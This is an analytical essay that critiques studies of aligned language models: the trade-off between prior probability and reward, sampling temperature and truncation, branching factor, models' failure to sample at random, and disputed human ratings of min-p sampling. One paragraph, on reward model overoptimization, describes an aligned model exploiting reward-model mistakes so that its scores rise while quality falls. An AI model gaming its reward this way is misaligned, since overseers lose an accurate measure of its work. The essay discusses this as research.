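Even when the kept tokens are the same, the sum need not stay constant. By step 2 of the proof, average log p plus average reward/β equals average log q+ plus log Z. This holds for any collection of texts, including those from an adapted model. But adaptors exist to change how probable the sampled texts are under the model, so they also change average log q+. The table gives the expected averages for several settings of the aligned model, calculated before rounding:

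| Setting | Average log p | Average reward | Sum | Average log q+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptor | −1.50 | 1.24 | −0.26 | −1.20 |
| Nucleus, π = 0.9 | −1.42 | 1.25 | −0.16 | −1.10 |
| Temperature, τ = 0.5 | −1.55 | 1.45 | −0.10 | −1.04 |
| Temperature, τ = 2 | −1.54 | 1.11 | −0.43 | −1.37 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | −1.60 | 1.58 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

Nucleus sampling improves both averages because it removes only the fourth reply, which is improbable under the prior and has a below-average reward. It would keep the same three replies if applied to the prior, so the assumption about truncation holds exactly here, but the two averages still don't trade off. A temperature of 2 makes both averages worse. Only the low temperature and top-k sampling raise the average reward while lowering the average log-probability, and in both cases the gain is larger than the loss.

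More generally, an adaptor that raises average log q+ has to improve at least one of the two averages and may improve both, while one that lowers it has to make at least one worse.

The appendix doesn't cover temperature at all, because temperature rescales probabilities. For whole texts, the distribution at temperature τ is proportional to

p(y)^(1/τ) × exp(r(y)/(βτ))

So a higher temperature flattens the prior and also weakens the reward, as a larger β would. Average reward can then move either way. As 1/τ rises, it changes at the rate

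Cov(r, log p) + Var(r)/β

with both terms calculated for texts sampled at the current temperature. A higher temperature raises average reward only where this rate is negative, and for that, high-reward texts must be much less probable under the prior than low-reward ones. If the two are positively correlated among the model's texts, as Tan and colleagues expect of a good prior, lowering the temperature raises average reward, and it raises average log-probability too. Their prediction that high temperatures increase reward therefore conflicts with their own expectation about single texts, at least for this whole-text version of temperature. Token-by-token temperature can behave differently in longer texts.

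### Texts that are equally probable under the aligned model

An exact trade-off does follow from step 1 if average log q+ stays fixed. For two corpora A and B with the same average log-probability under the aligned model,

average log p in A − average log p in B = −(average reward in A − average reward in B)/β

With β = 0.1, each extra half point of reward lowers the log-probability under the prior by 5 nats, which typically makes the texts about 150 times less probable. The equation applies even to two single texts and doesn't require independence. It assumes that q+ is the exact optimum for the reward in question, or that the reward is the one the model implies.

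The tradeoff follows almost by definition. A text's probability under the aligned model increases with both its prior probability and its reward, so among texts with equal probability under that model, those with less of one must have more of the other. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning for translation in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. For a source sentence x and a translation y, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), where the first factor represents accuracy and the second fluency. They assume that a translator chooses among good translations for which p(y | x) is close to its maximum. The product is then roughly constant, so more accurate translations in this set tend to be less fluent.

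Lim and colleagues checked this in a simulation in which sentences were random numbers and each source had 10,000 candidate translations. Among the 10% of candidates with the highest p(y | x), most sources showed a negative correlation between the two factors. The correlation was usually weaker across all candidates. But one source near the centre of the distribution showed no trade-off even within the top 10%, so choosing texts of roughly equal probability doesn't guarantee a trade-off. By the covariance formula, an aligned model's log p and reward are negatively correlated in a set of texts, or across a set of sampling settings, exactly when the variance of log q+ is less than the sum of the variances of log p and reward/β.

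## Experiments on the trade-off, and what produces the correlation

Algebra can't show whether log-probability under the aligned model varies little enough across real sampling settings to produce a trade-off. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, another version of their trade-off paper, report three experiments, each with a strong negative correlation between corpora:

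| Experiment | Reward | Between single texts | Between corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model with 1,000 strings | log (p+/p) | +0.43 | −0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B with RLHF | A reward model's score | +0.38 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B with DPO | Implied by q+ and p | Positive | −0.97 |

The figures for single texts are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values. Those for corpora are ordinary linear correlations.

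The experiments' designs largely explain the negative figures. Tan and colleagues treat the figures as confirmation of their theory and don't discuss the alternative explanations given here, which follow arithmetically from the designs.

### The toy model

For the toy experiment, Tan and colleagues let 1,000 arbitrary objects stand for strings and gave them random probabilities under an aligned model p+. They rescaled these probabilities, added random noise and normalised the result to get a prior p. Each string's reward is log p+(y) − log p(y), so p+ is the exact optimum for β = 1. They then tuned the scaling and noise until log-probability and reward were positively correlated across strings.

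Ordinary corpora of 100,000 draws would all have nearly the same averages. To get a wider range, the researchers built 1,000 corpora with causal bootstrapping, a form of weighted resampling, and spread them evenly over ten bands of average log-probability under the prior. They classed a corpus as typical if its average information content was close to the entropy of p+. The correlation of −0.92 applies only to the typical corpora.

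This selection is enough to produce the correlation. Because of how the reward is defined, average log-probability under the prior plus average reward equals average log-probability under p+. The ten bands make the log-probability under the prior vary, and the selection keeps the sum nearly fixed, so the reward has to fall when that log-probability rises. If the remaining variation in the sum is uncorrelated with the log-probability under the prior, a correlation of −0.92 means that the sum's standard deviation is about 43% of that log-probability's. The experiment illustrates the algebra correctly, but it doesn't show that corpora drawn in the normal way would show the same trade-off.

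Tan and colleagues add that typical corpora are far more probable than the others, by a factor of 10⁸⁴ at the median. This is a difference of only 195 nats in the log-probability of a whole corpus. With random probabilities of the kind they used, the log-probability of an ordinary corpus of 100,000 draws has a standard deviation of about 377 nats, so two corpora drawn in the normal way can easily differ by more than that. A corpus can also fall outside the typical set because it is too probable. For example, one that repeats the most probable string 100,000 times is more probable than any typical corpus.

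The +0.43 correlation across single strings appears to weight all 1,000 strings equally. In a distribution of this kind, the less probable half of the strings has only about 0.03% of the total probability, so the model would almost never generate half of the data. The correlation among strings that the model does generate could be quite different, and it is this correlation that determines how ordinary corpora behave.

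### Llama 2 with RLHF

The main experiment used three published models based on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta: a prior, a reward model, and an aligned model trained from the prior with that reward model. Tan and colleagues chose 1,000 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and generated two replies to each, for 2,000 texts per sampling setting. They repeated this for several adaptors, each at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5.

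They count five adaptors and 25 settings, but they list six adaptor settings (top-k with k = 30 and 50, nucleus with π = 0.90 and 0.95, η-sampling and locally typical sampling), plus plain sampling as a baseline. The true number of settings may therefore be 30 or 35.

Generating many separate corpora would have taken too much computation, so for each setting the researchers drew 200,000 texts with replacement from the same 2,000, using the Metropolis–Hastings step to correct for local normalisation, and averaged the log-probabilities and rewards. They did this 2,000 times per setting, and the resulting 50,000 resampled corpora gave the correlation of −0.93.

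The correlation of −0.93 is in effect based on a few dozen points, one for each setting, rather than 50,000. Each resampled corpus contains each of its setting's 2,000 texts about 100 times, so corpora from the same setting are nearly identical. Suppose the log-probabilities of single replies have a standard deviation of 100 nats. The averages of the resampled corpora would then have a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, whereas the true uncertainty from having only 2,000 texts is about 2.2 nats, ten times as much. If the settings differ by tens of nats, a plot of the 50,000 corpora shows a tight cluster for each setting.

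The correlation is probably not a fluke, since one that strong would be very unlikely among 25 unrelated points. But the researchers chose the settings rather than sampling them at random, and a different choice could give a different correlation. The four replies from the earlier sections show how much this can matter. Across the five settings calculated for them (no adaptor, nucleus sampling, two temperatures and top-k), the correlation between average log-probability and average reward is −0.57. Using the same model and rewards but only three of those settings (no adaptor, nucleus sampling and the temperature of 2), it is +0.82.

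A more direct test would have been to check an equation that must hold if the aligned model is the exact optimum: average log p + average reward/β = average log q+ + C, where C is the same in every setting. Anyone with the three models and the value of β can calculate these averages. A correlation gives only the direction of the relation and how closely the points follow a line, while this equation also predicts how many nats log-probability should fall for each additional point of reward.

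### Control through sampling settings

Tan and colleagues report that higher temperatures gave replies with lower log-probability under the prior and higher reward. At a temperature of 1, every adaptor gave higher log-probability and lower reward than plain sampling. These results match their predictions and have the most practical interest of any in the experiment, because a user can change the temperature without retraining the model.

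One reported comparison contradicts the paper's account of the trade-off. Nucleus sampling removes more tokens with π = 0.90 than with π = 0.95, so by that account π = 0.90 should give more probable text and lower reward. The paper instead reports lower reward for π = 0.95 and describes this as expected, which may be a wording error.

The theory explains the temperature result only if high-reward replies to a prompt are much less probable under the prior than low-reward ones, but the correlation of +0.38 across single texts suggests the opposite. So either the correlation is negative among replies to the same prompt, or the result depends on something the theory leaves out, such as token-by-token temperature, imperfect training or the length of the replies.

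The researchers also found similar results without the Metropolis–Hastings correction, which accepted over 95% of the samples for every adaptor. They conclude that local normalisation approximates global normalisation well in practice.

Such a high acceptance rate is surprising at a temperature like 0.5. Suppose two replies are identical except that the model faced one extra even choice between two tokens while writing the second. Since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, their correction factors differ by a factor of two, and the procedure accepts a move from the first to the second only half the time. Real replies differ by many such choices. If the logarithms of the correction factors are normally distributed, an acceptance rate of 95% requires a standard deviation of only about 0.09 nats between whole replies, and a standard deviation of 1 nat would lower the rate to 48%. The replies may have been very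 predictable, or the program may have calculated the ratio differently from the description. Anyone who relies on the approximation should check the acceptance rate for their own model.

### Simpson's paradox

The change of sign between single texts and corpora is a case of Simpson's paradox. Tan and colleagues take the idea from the translation study by Lim and colleagues. Here is a made-up example with two translations each of an easy and a difficult sentence, rated for accuracy and fluency out of 25:

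| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 25 | 23 |
| Easy | B | 23 | 25 |
| Difficult | C | 15 | 12 |
| Difficult | D | 12 | 15 |

For each sentence, the more accurate translation is less fluent. Across all four translations, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is +0.89, because translations of the easy sentence score higher on both. A translator choosing between A and B still has to trade accuracy against fluency, even though the overall correlation is positive.

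Lim and colleagues give a real example, the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book." A German translation that uses the everyday verb for "gave" had a fluency of 25.0 and an accuracy of 23.0. Another translation, which uses the exact verb for "issued" but in a past tense found mainly in formal writing, had a fluency of 23.0 and an accuracy of 25.0.

They looked for the pattern in three collections of translations by professionals, learners and machines, using a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters to estimate accuracy and fluency as log-probabilities. In every collection, the two estimates were negatively correlated among the translations of most source sentences but positively correlated across the whole collection, with coefficients between 0.625 and 0.685. Human ratings of accuracy and fluency, available for two of the collections, were also negatively correlated for most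 source sentences. Across each whole collection, the ratings were positively correlated for the machine translations (0.392) and hardly correlated for the learners' translations (−0.085).

Length could explain part of the positive correlations. A long source sentence usually has a long translation, so both log-probabilities are lower than for a short sentence. Lim and colleagues note that a longer text gets a lower fluency estimate even if it is perfectly idiomatic. Length also affects the human ratings, because they subtract points for each error and a long sentence has room for more errors of both kinds.

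The negative correlations for a single source are more convincing because the source's length is fixed. Even so, part of the trade-off in the human ratings may come from how annotators classify errors. If two translations have one error each, and the annotator classifies one error as accuracy and the other as fluency, the ratings show a trade-off even though neither translator had to trade one for the other.

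### Two meanings of "corpus level"

The two studies are less parallel than they appear because they use "corpus level" differently. Lim and colleagues use it for a correlation across all the single translations in a collection, while Tan and colleagues use it for a correlation between the averages of whole corpora. The positive corpus-level correlation in the translation study therefore corresponds to the +0.38 correlation across single replies in the Llama experiment. The negative correlation for a single source corresponds to a correlation across several replies to the same prompt, which Tan and colleagues do not report.

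The data for this comparison should exist. If every setting used the same 1,000 prompts, each prompt has 50 replies, two from each of the 25 settings. A strong negative correlation within prompts would resolve the puzzle about temperature and support the idea of a trade-off among the answers a user could get. A positive correlation would mean the trade-off appears only when settings are compared.

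Comparing replies to the same prompt would also avoid a problem with the +0.38 correlation. Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so a correlation across all replies includes arbitrary offsets between prompts. The averages for each setting don't have this problem if every setting uses the same prompts, because the offsets then shift every average equally.

### Length

Tan and colleagues divide the total log-probability of a corpus by the number of texts, not the number of tokens, so a setting that produces longer replies will usually have a lower average. If every reply has a log-probability of −1.5 nats per token under the prior, a setting with 100-token replies averages −150 nats and one with 150-token replies averages −225. If the reward model also favours longer replies, the second setting has the higher reward, and length alone produces a trade-off between probability and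 reward.

It isn't clear that this happened. A preference for long replies would also tend to make log-probability and reward negatively correlated among single replies, but that correlation was positive. Raising the temperature can also either lengthen or shorten replies, because it makes the end-of-string token more probable where it was unlikely and less probable where it was likely. The average length for each setting would show how serious the problem is. If the correlation persisted with log-probability per token, or among replies of similar length, length could be ruled out as the main cause.

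### The DPO experiment

The third experiment repeats the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral 7B. Its developers trained it with DPO on 192,000 examples of preferences about style, informativeness and harmlessness. Tan and colleagues used the reward implied by the aligned model and the prior. They print the formula as q+(y)/p(y), without a logarithm. The omission is probably a misprint, since a few texts with enormous ratios would otherwise dominate every average.

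With the logarithm, the reward is log q+(y) − log p(y), so the experiment correlates log p with a quantity that contains −log p. This tends to produce a negative correlation even if the two models are unrelated. If average log p and average log q+ were uncorrelated across settings and had the same standard deviation, the correlation would be −0.71. If the standard deviation of log q+ were instead a quarter of that of log p, the correlation would be −0.97, the figure in the paper.

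In practice the two log-probabilities are related, because some texts are likely under both models and others are unlikely under both. The correlation is negative exactly when log q+ changes, on average, by less than 1 nat for each nat of change in log p. The −0.97 therefore shows that, as the settings changed, the replies lost probability faster under the prior than under the aligned model. It does not show whether the replies got better, because the calculation includes no measure of quality.

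Length makes this problem worse. Suppose that each token contributes −1.5 nats to log p and +0.2 to the implied reward. Replies of 100 tokens then have a log p of −150 and an implied reward of 20, while replies of 150 tokens have −225 and 30. Differences in length alone would produce a perfect negative correlation between log p and the implied reward.

The trade-off also can't continue at all temperatures. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the average implied reward is the KL divergence from q+ to p, which is never negative. At a very high temperature, tokens are drawn almost uniformly from the vocabulary, so the average implied reward per token is close to KL(u ‖ p) − KL(u ‖ q+), where u is the uniform distribution. This is negative if alignment has made the model's choices less uniform than the prior's, which is the usual effect. The implied reward must then fall at some point as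 the temperature rises, while the text keeps getting less probable under the prior. The five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 evidently didn't reach that point, or didn't go far enough past it to change the correlation.

### Reward and human judgement

No person rated the replies in any of these experiments. The Llama experiment measures quality with the same reward model used to train the aligned model. This suits a test of the proposition, which concerns that reward, but it is a poor measure of quality because the aligned model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes during training.

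Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this risk in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, but the experiment shows that reward can keep rising while quality falls.

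Tan and colleagues are aware of the problem and suggest that users might counter it by deliberately choosing settings with lower reward. To do so, a user needs to know whether higher reward still means better text, and the reward model can't be used to determine that. If the Llama model was already past the point where higher reward stops meaning better text, the high-temperature replies with the highest rewards could be the worst ones.

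The gap between reward and human judgement probably also depends on the kind of answer, since Jiang and colleagues found it was wider where annotators disagreed. Replies to requests for help often differ in tone, detail and length, and people disagree about these qualities. A modest difference in average reward between two settings may therefore not match any difference that readers would agree on.

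The translation study measured the trade-off between accuracy and fluency in the same texts using both the model's probabilities and human ratings. On average, both measures showed a trade-off. Lim and colleagues expected source sentences with a strong trade-off in the probabilities to have a strong one in the ratings too, but the correlation was only 0.003 for the learners' translations and 0.022 for the machine translations. The model's probabilities therefore barely predicted which sentences would force a human translator to choose between accuracy and fluency.

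## How sampling settings affect aligned models, and what raters prefer

A sampling adaptor can only adjust the probabilities the model produces. If one token has nearly all the probability at most steps, moderate changes in temperature or truncation will hardly alter the text.

### The branching factor

*LLM Probability Concentration* measures how much choice a model has left with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the entropy per token:

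B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's texts in nats and N is their length in tokens. If the model chooses evenly among 12 tokens at every step, B is 12. If one token has a probability of 97% at every step and three others have 1% each, B is about 1.18.

Even a small branching factor B allows many different texts. With B = 1.2, a 100-token reply has 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, effective versions. With B = 3, it has about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Like entropy, the branching factor counts paraphrases as different texts.

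The researchers compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, news, stories, writing under constraints, and random strings. They drew 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at π = 0.9. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and at the beginning of a reply by as much as ten, from 12 to 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

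Nucleus sampling makes a confident model look slightly more certain than it is. If one token has a probability of 92% and another has 8%, nucleus sampling at π = 0.9 keeps only the first. The study then counts one option at that step, but the full distribution has a branching factor of 1.32.

The training stage that lowered the branching factor most varied between models. For stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13B version, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another set of published models, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, brought it to 2.17.

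The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, even in base models and with random strings. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own output, while alignment sets a lower starting level. Sampling settings can change the output most near the beginning of a reply, or just after something unexpected in the context.

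Another of the study's claims is doubtful. The researchers cut a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy fell. They conclude that the model commits itself to a line of reasoning and that departing from it late is harmful. But if the same model samples new endings for the same beginnings with the same settings, those endings have the same distribution as the old ones, so by the chain rule average accuracy should stay the same. Something else must have caused the drop, such as choosing beginnings mostly from correct answers.

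### How much accuracy depends on the settings

The researchers also tested whether a low branching factor makes a model less sensitive to sampling settings. They used the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and had the models reason before answering. The table compares the usual setting with plain sampling at a temperature of 1.

| Model | τ = 0.6, π = 0.9 | τ = 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
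|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The paper summarises the drop for aligned models as less than 10%, but the aligned 8B model lost 12.5 percentage points, not much less than the 17 points its base model lost. The larger pair of models supports the claim much better.

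The branching factor doesn't explain these differences well either. At the usual setting it was 1.35 for the 8B base model and 1.31 for the aligned one, so the two were almost equally concentrated. A model that is nearly always right varies little in accuracy between samples whatever its branching factor, although the paper calls the branching factor a strong predictor of this variation. The 8B and 70B models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of their accuracy on single answers was 27.1 for the 8B model and 14.3 for the 70B model.

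Higher temperatures can ruin an aligned model's answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems and found these accuracies:

| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus, π = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.4% | 48.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

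A branching factor close to 1 does not protect a model from a high temperature, which raises the probability of the whole tail at once. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens have a probability of 10⁻⁸ each, or 0.05% in total, and one good token has the rest. At τ = 2, each unsuitable token has a weight of 10⁻⁴, so their total weight is 5, compared with about 1 for the good token. The model would then draw an unsuitable token 83% of the time. At τ = 1.5, it would do so 19% of the time, which is still enough to spoil nearly every solution.

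It is therefore fair to call aligned models insensitive to sampling settings only when the models are large and the temperature is moderate. Users of hosted models may not be able to raise the temperature far beyond that range. For example, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o allows temperatures up to 2. Open software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM also offers min-p sampling.

### Asking a model to choose at random

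Asking a model for a random choice is a good test of what sampling settings can do, because the right distribution is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o each such request 200 times at temperature 1. On each of the six tasks that called for a mixture of answers, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls.

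In one task, researchers asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. So the instruction affected the output only by determining which answer the model always gave.

The model also has favourites when the prompt just asks for a random number. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Other models are very different from one another:

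| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Share of the most common answer from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 86% |

The 94% figure describes GPT-4o and shouldn't be generalized to all aligned models. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in its 200 calls, compared with about 87 for a perfectly even random choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only one.

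Alignment appears to cause much of this. In three families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers averaged 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the aligned ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so its maximum is 1. The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the aligned models had none, which could have affected the comparison. But with the same prompt for both, the distance was still 0.20 for the Qwen2.5 base model and 0.46 for its aligned version.

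### What temperature and truncation can't restore

Jang and colleagues also looked directly at GPT-4o's probabilities, reporting the gap between the two most probable answers as a difference in logits, which equals the logarithm of the odds between them. The gap was 3.75 nats for a choice among three options, 9.21 for an even choice between 1 and 5, 14.75 for the 70:30 choice between A and B, and more than 16 for a task with five unequal options.

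Temperature divides this gap by τ. With a gap of 14 nats, the odds at τ = 1 are e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one. At τ = 2 the gap is 7 nats and the odds are still about 1,100 to one, so a user who made 200 calls would probably see only one answer. With a gap of 3.75 nats, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the odds from about 43 to one to 6.5 to one, which the user would notice.

To get odds of 70 to 30 from a gap of 14 nats, τ would have to be 14/log(7/3), or about 16.5. At that temperature, most of the probability goes to unlikely tokens. If 50,000 other tokens each lie 25 nats below the most likely token, they have a combined weight of about 11,000, compared with 1.43 for the two proper answers. The model would give one of the proper answers about once in 7,700 draws.

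Truncation can't help because it doesn't change the odds between the tokens it keeps. At a gap of 14 nats, the rival answer has a probability of less than one in a million, so nucleus sampling and min-p remove it at their usual settings. A much looser threshold would keep it, but the odds against it would still be 1.2 million to one. Only a rule that removed the favourite would make the rival more likely, and no common rule does that when the favourite has nearly all the probability.

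Changing the prompt can do more. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of people described by six attributes, such as age, income and party. For 20 of these questions and five such descriptions, they repeated each combination 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. One real person might be just as consistent, but a description with six attributes fits many people who disagree. Here is the distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents:

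- 0.46 with the ordinary prompt
- 0.36 when each call used a random order of options, wording of the question and position of the description
- 0.22 when a single call asked for the whole distribution of answers

By comparison, on a subset of 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the distance by only 0.016. No nucleus threshold lowered it by more than 0.007.

Verbalized Sampling also asks the model for the whole distribution. On the random-choice tasks, this reduced the average distance from 0.52 to 0.03, whether the model stated probabilities or wrote a list of 20 draws. But the lists came out in nearly the same order every time, so the model was composing them to have the right proportions, not drawing at random. A user who needs one unpredictable answer still has to draw it from the list with a separate random number generator.

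### How favourites settle during training

The favourite number is often already present in the base model. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, followed 15 random-choice tasks through the training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from a plain "The number is" to a joke about a mystical orb, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each beginning.

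In the base models, the beginning of the reply strongly affected which numbers came up. After SFT it had very little effect, and nearly all beginnings led to the same distribution. That distribution resembled one that the base model had already produced for one of the 100 beginnings, called the seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the seed's main peaks. By the end, the probability on these peaks was about 1.43 times its base-model level for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. The exception was random numbers from 1 to 500, where probability didn't concentrate on the peaks.

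Samanta and colleagues compare the process to a crystal growing from a seed. They find the seed by searching 100 base distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model, so some resemblance is guaranteed. They also report that a seed from one model family predicts the result in another. But they chose that seed because it was close to the second family's fine-tuned output, so this isn't a prediction in the usual sense. Naming the seed before fine-tuning would be a stronger test, which they leave to future work.

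The loss of sensitivity to how the reply begins is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the seed. It also fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that a helpful-sounding opening makes a base model converge on one metaphor. In a related experiment in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a small aligned model supplied single words whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped.

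These results seem to conflict with the survey experiment, where varied prompts worked, perhaps because the two studies varied different things. Samanta and colleagues changed the words that introduce the answer, while Jang and colleagues changed the question and the order of the options. Jang and colleagues also found that changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect, so an aligned model may respond only to some kinds of variation.

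### Human ratings of min-p

Human ratings are needed to tell whether the variety a setting adds is worth having. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B for a creative story at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. They used plain sampling, nucleus sampling and min-p, with a strict and a loose threshold for each of the last two. They recruited 70 regular chatbot users through Prolific and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. For each setting, these raters read three stories and scored the set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity.

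The average quality scores are below. Plain sampling appears twice because the raters scored it once alongside the strict thresholds and once alongside the loose ones.

| Sampler | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the strict group | 7.55 | 7.76 | 6.75 |
| Nucleus, π = 0.1 | 5.96 | 5.43 | 5.75 |
| Min-p, 0.2 | 7.06 | 7.62 | 7.74 |
| Plain, with the loose group | 7.96 | 7.85 | 6.83 |
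| Nucleus, π = 0.9 | 7.67 | 7.75 | 7.11 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 8.02 | 7.98 | 7.57 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that min-p gives better and more diverse text than nucleus sampling, especially at high temperatures. Much of the difference comes from the strict nucleus threshold. With π = 0.1, nucleus sampling nearly always picks the most probable token, so the three stories in a set are almost the same. Raters gave these sets about 2 out of 10 for diversity. At the loose thresholds, the two samplers' results are much closer.

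### The re-analysis

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the raters' individual scores and found that the first versions of Nguyen and colleagues' min-p paper had left out all the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the table in the final version.

The original paper claimed that min-p scored higher "across all settings", based on a single test on the pooled scores. A pooled test can show only that min-p was better on average, and the nearly identical stories at π = 0.1 pulled down the average for nucleus sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests at the loose thresholds, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers at each temperature, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides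 the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at τ = 3 remained significant.

The original paper had reported that participants often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues also read the raters' comments, and by their count, more raters said they preferred plain sampling than said they preferred min-p, which was only slightly ahead of nucleus sampling. This count depends on how critics of the paper interpreted free-text answers, but they have published their labels for others to check.

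The re-analysis's claim that min-p "did not outperform" the other samplers may be a slight overcorrection. At the loose thresholds, min-p had the highest average quality and diversity at all three temperatures. If the three samplers were equally good, min-p would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of ranking first in quality all three times. With the strict threshold, however, min-p scored below plain sampling at temperatures of 1 and 2. The data are compatible with min-p having a small advantage or none.

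### One set of stories for each setting

The main problem with the design is that everyone read the same three stories for a given setting. A significant test therefore shows that people preferred those stories, which might have been unusually good by chance, and more raters wouldn't have solved this. The two rows for plain sampling give an idea of how large this effect is. At a temperature of 1 they used identical settings, yet their quality scores differ by 0.41 points, more than the 0.35 points between min-p and nucleus sampling at the loose thresholds.

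The blinding was also incomplete. The paper hid the samplers' names, but plain sampling was always Model A, nucleus sampling Model B and min-p Model C. Raters first saw Model B produce three nearly identical stories in several sections, which could have affected their later scores. The diversity scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", so it had no obvious place for a set of very different but dull stories.

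The temperature of 3 in this study can't have had its usual meaning. With plain sampling at that temperature, Llama 3.1 70B solved only 0.08% of GSM8K problems, which suggests that its output was gibberish, yet raters gave plain sampling about 6.8 out of 10. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the program that generated the stories applied the temperature after truncation. This would explain the good stories from min-p and nucleus sampling, because truncation would already have removed the least likely tokens, but it wouldn't explain those from plain sampling, which has no truncation. The program may have limited the choice of tokens in some other way.

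Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a second human study. They applied the temperature before truncation, used nucleus thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, replaced the three short passages with one complete story, gave raters more time and changed the scoring instructions. They say the results reinforce their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from the same results that min-p does better mainly in conditions where every sampler's scores are lower, and that someone who wants the best stories gains nothing by choosing it over plain or nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1. They also found a score that seems to be misreported as 7.80 in the paper, since the published data give 5.80.

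The two sides' results on mathematics problems are also consistent with each other. In the GSM8K table above, min-p is far ahead at a temperature of 1.5, but the best scores come from lower temperatures, where the samplers hardly differ. Schaeffer and colleagues tested base and aligned versions of nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampler, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. After they corrected the prompt format, min-p's best score was higher for 2 of 12 models. Min-p makes high temperatures less harmful, which is useful only to someone who has a reason to use them.

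### Smaller panels

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had 14 PhD students rate the output of Top-H, the rule that limits entropy. The min-p data suggest how large a difference a panel of that size can detect. For quality at a temperature of 1, the test statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues report implies that raters' individual preferences for min-p over nucleus sampling had a standard deviation of about 1.24 points. With 14 such raters, the average difference would have to be about 0.7 points to be significant at the 5% level, which is twice the actual difference in the min-p data.

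If each of the 14 raters picked a favourite between two samplers, 12 would have to agree for the result to be statistically significant. A panel like this can therefore confirm that one setting produces nonsense and another doesn't, but it can't rank two settings that both produce decent text. PhD students may also judge stories differently from other readers, and a panel drawn from one profession can't show whether they do.

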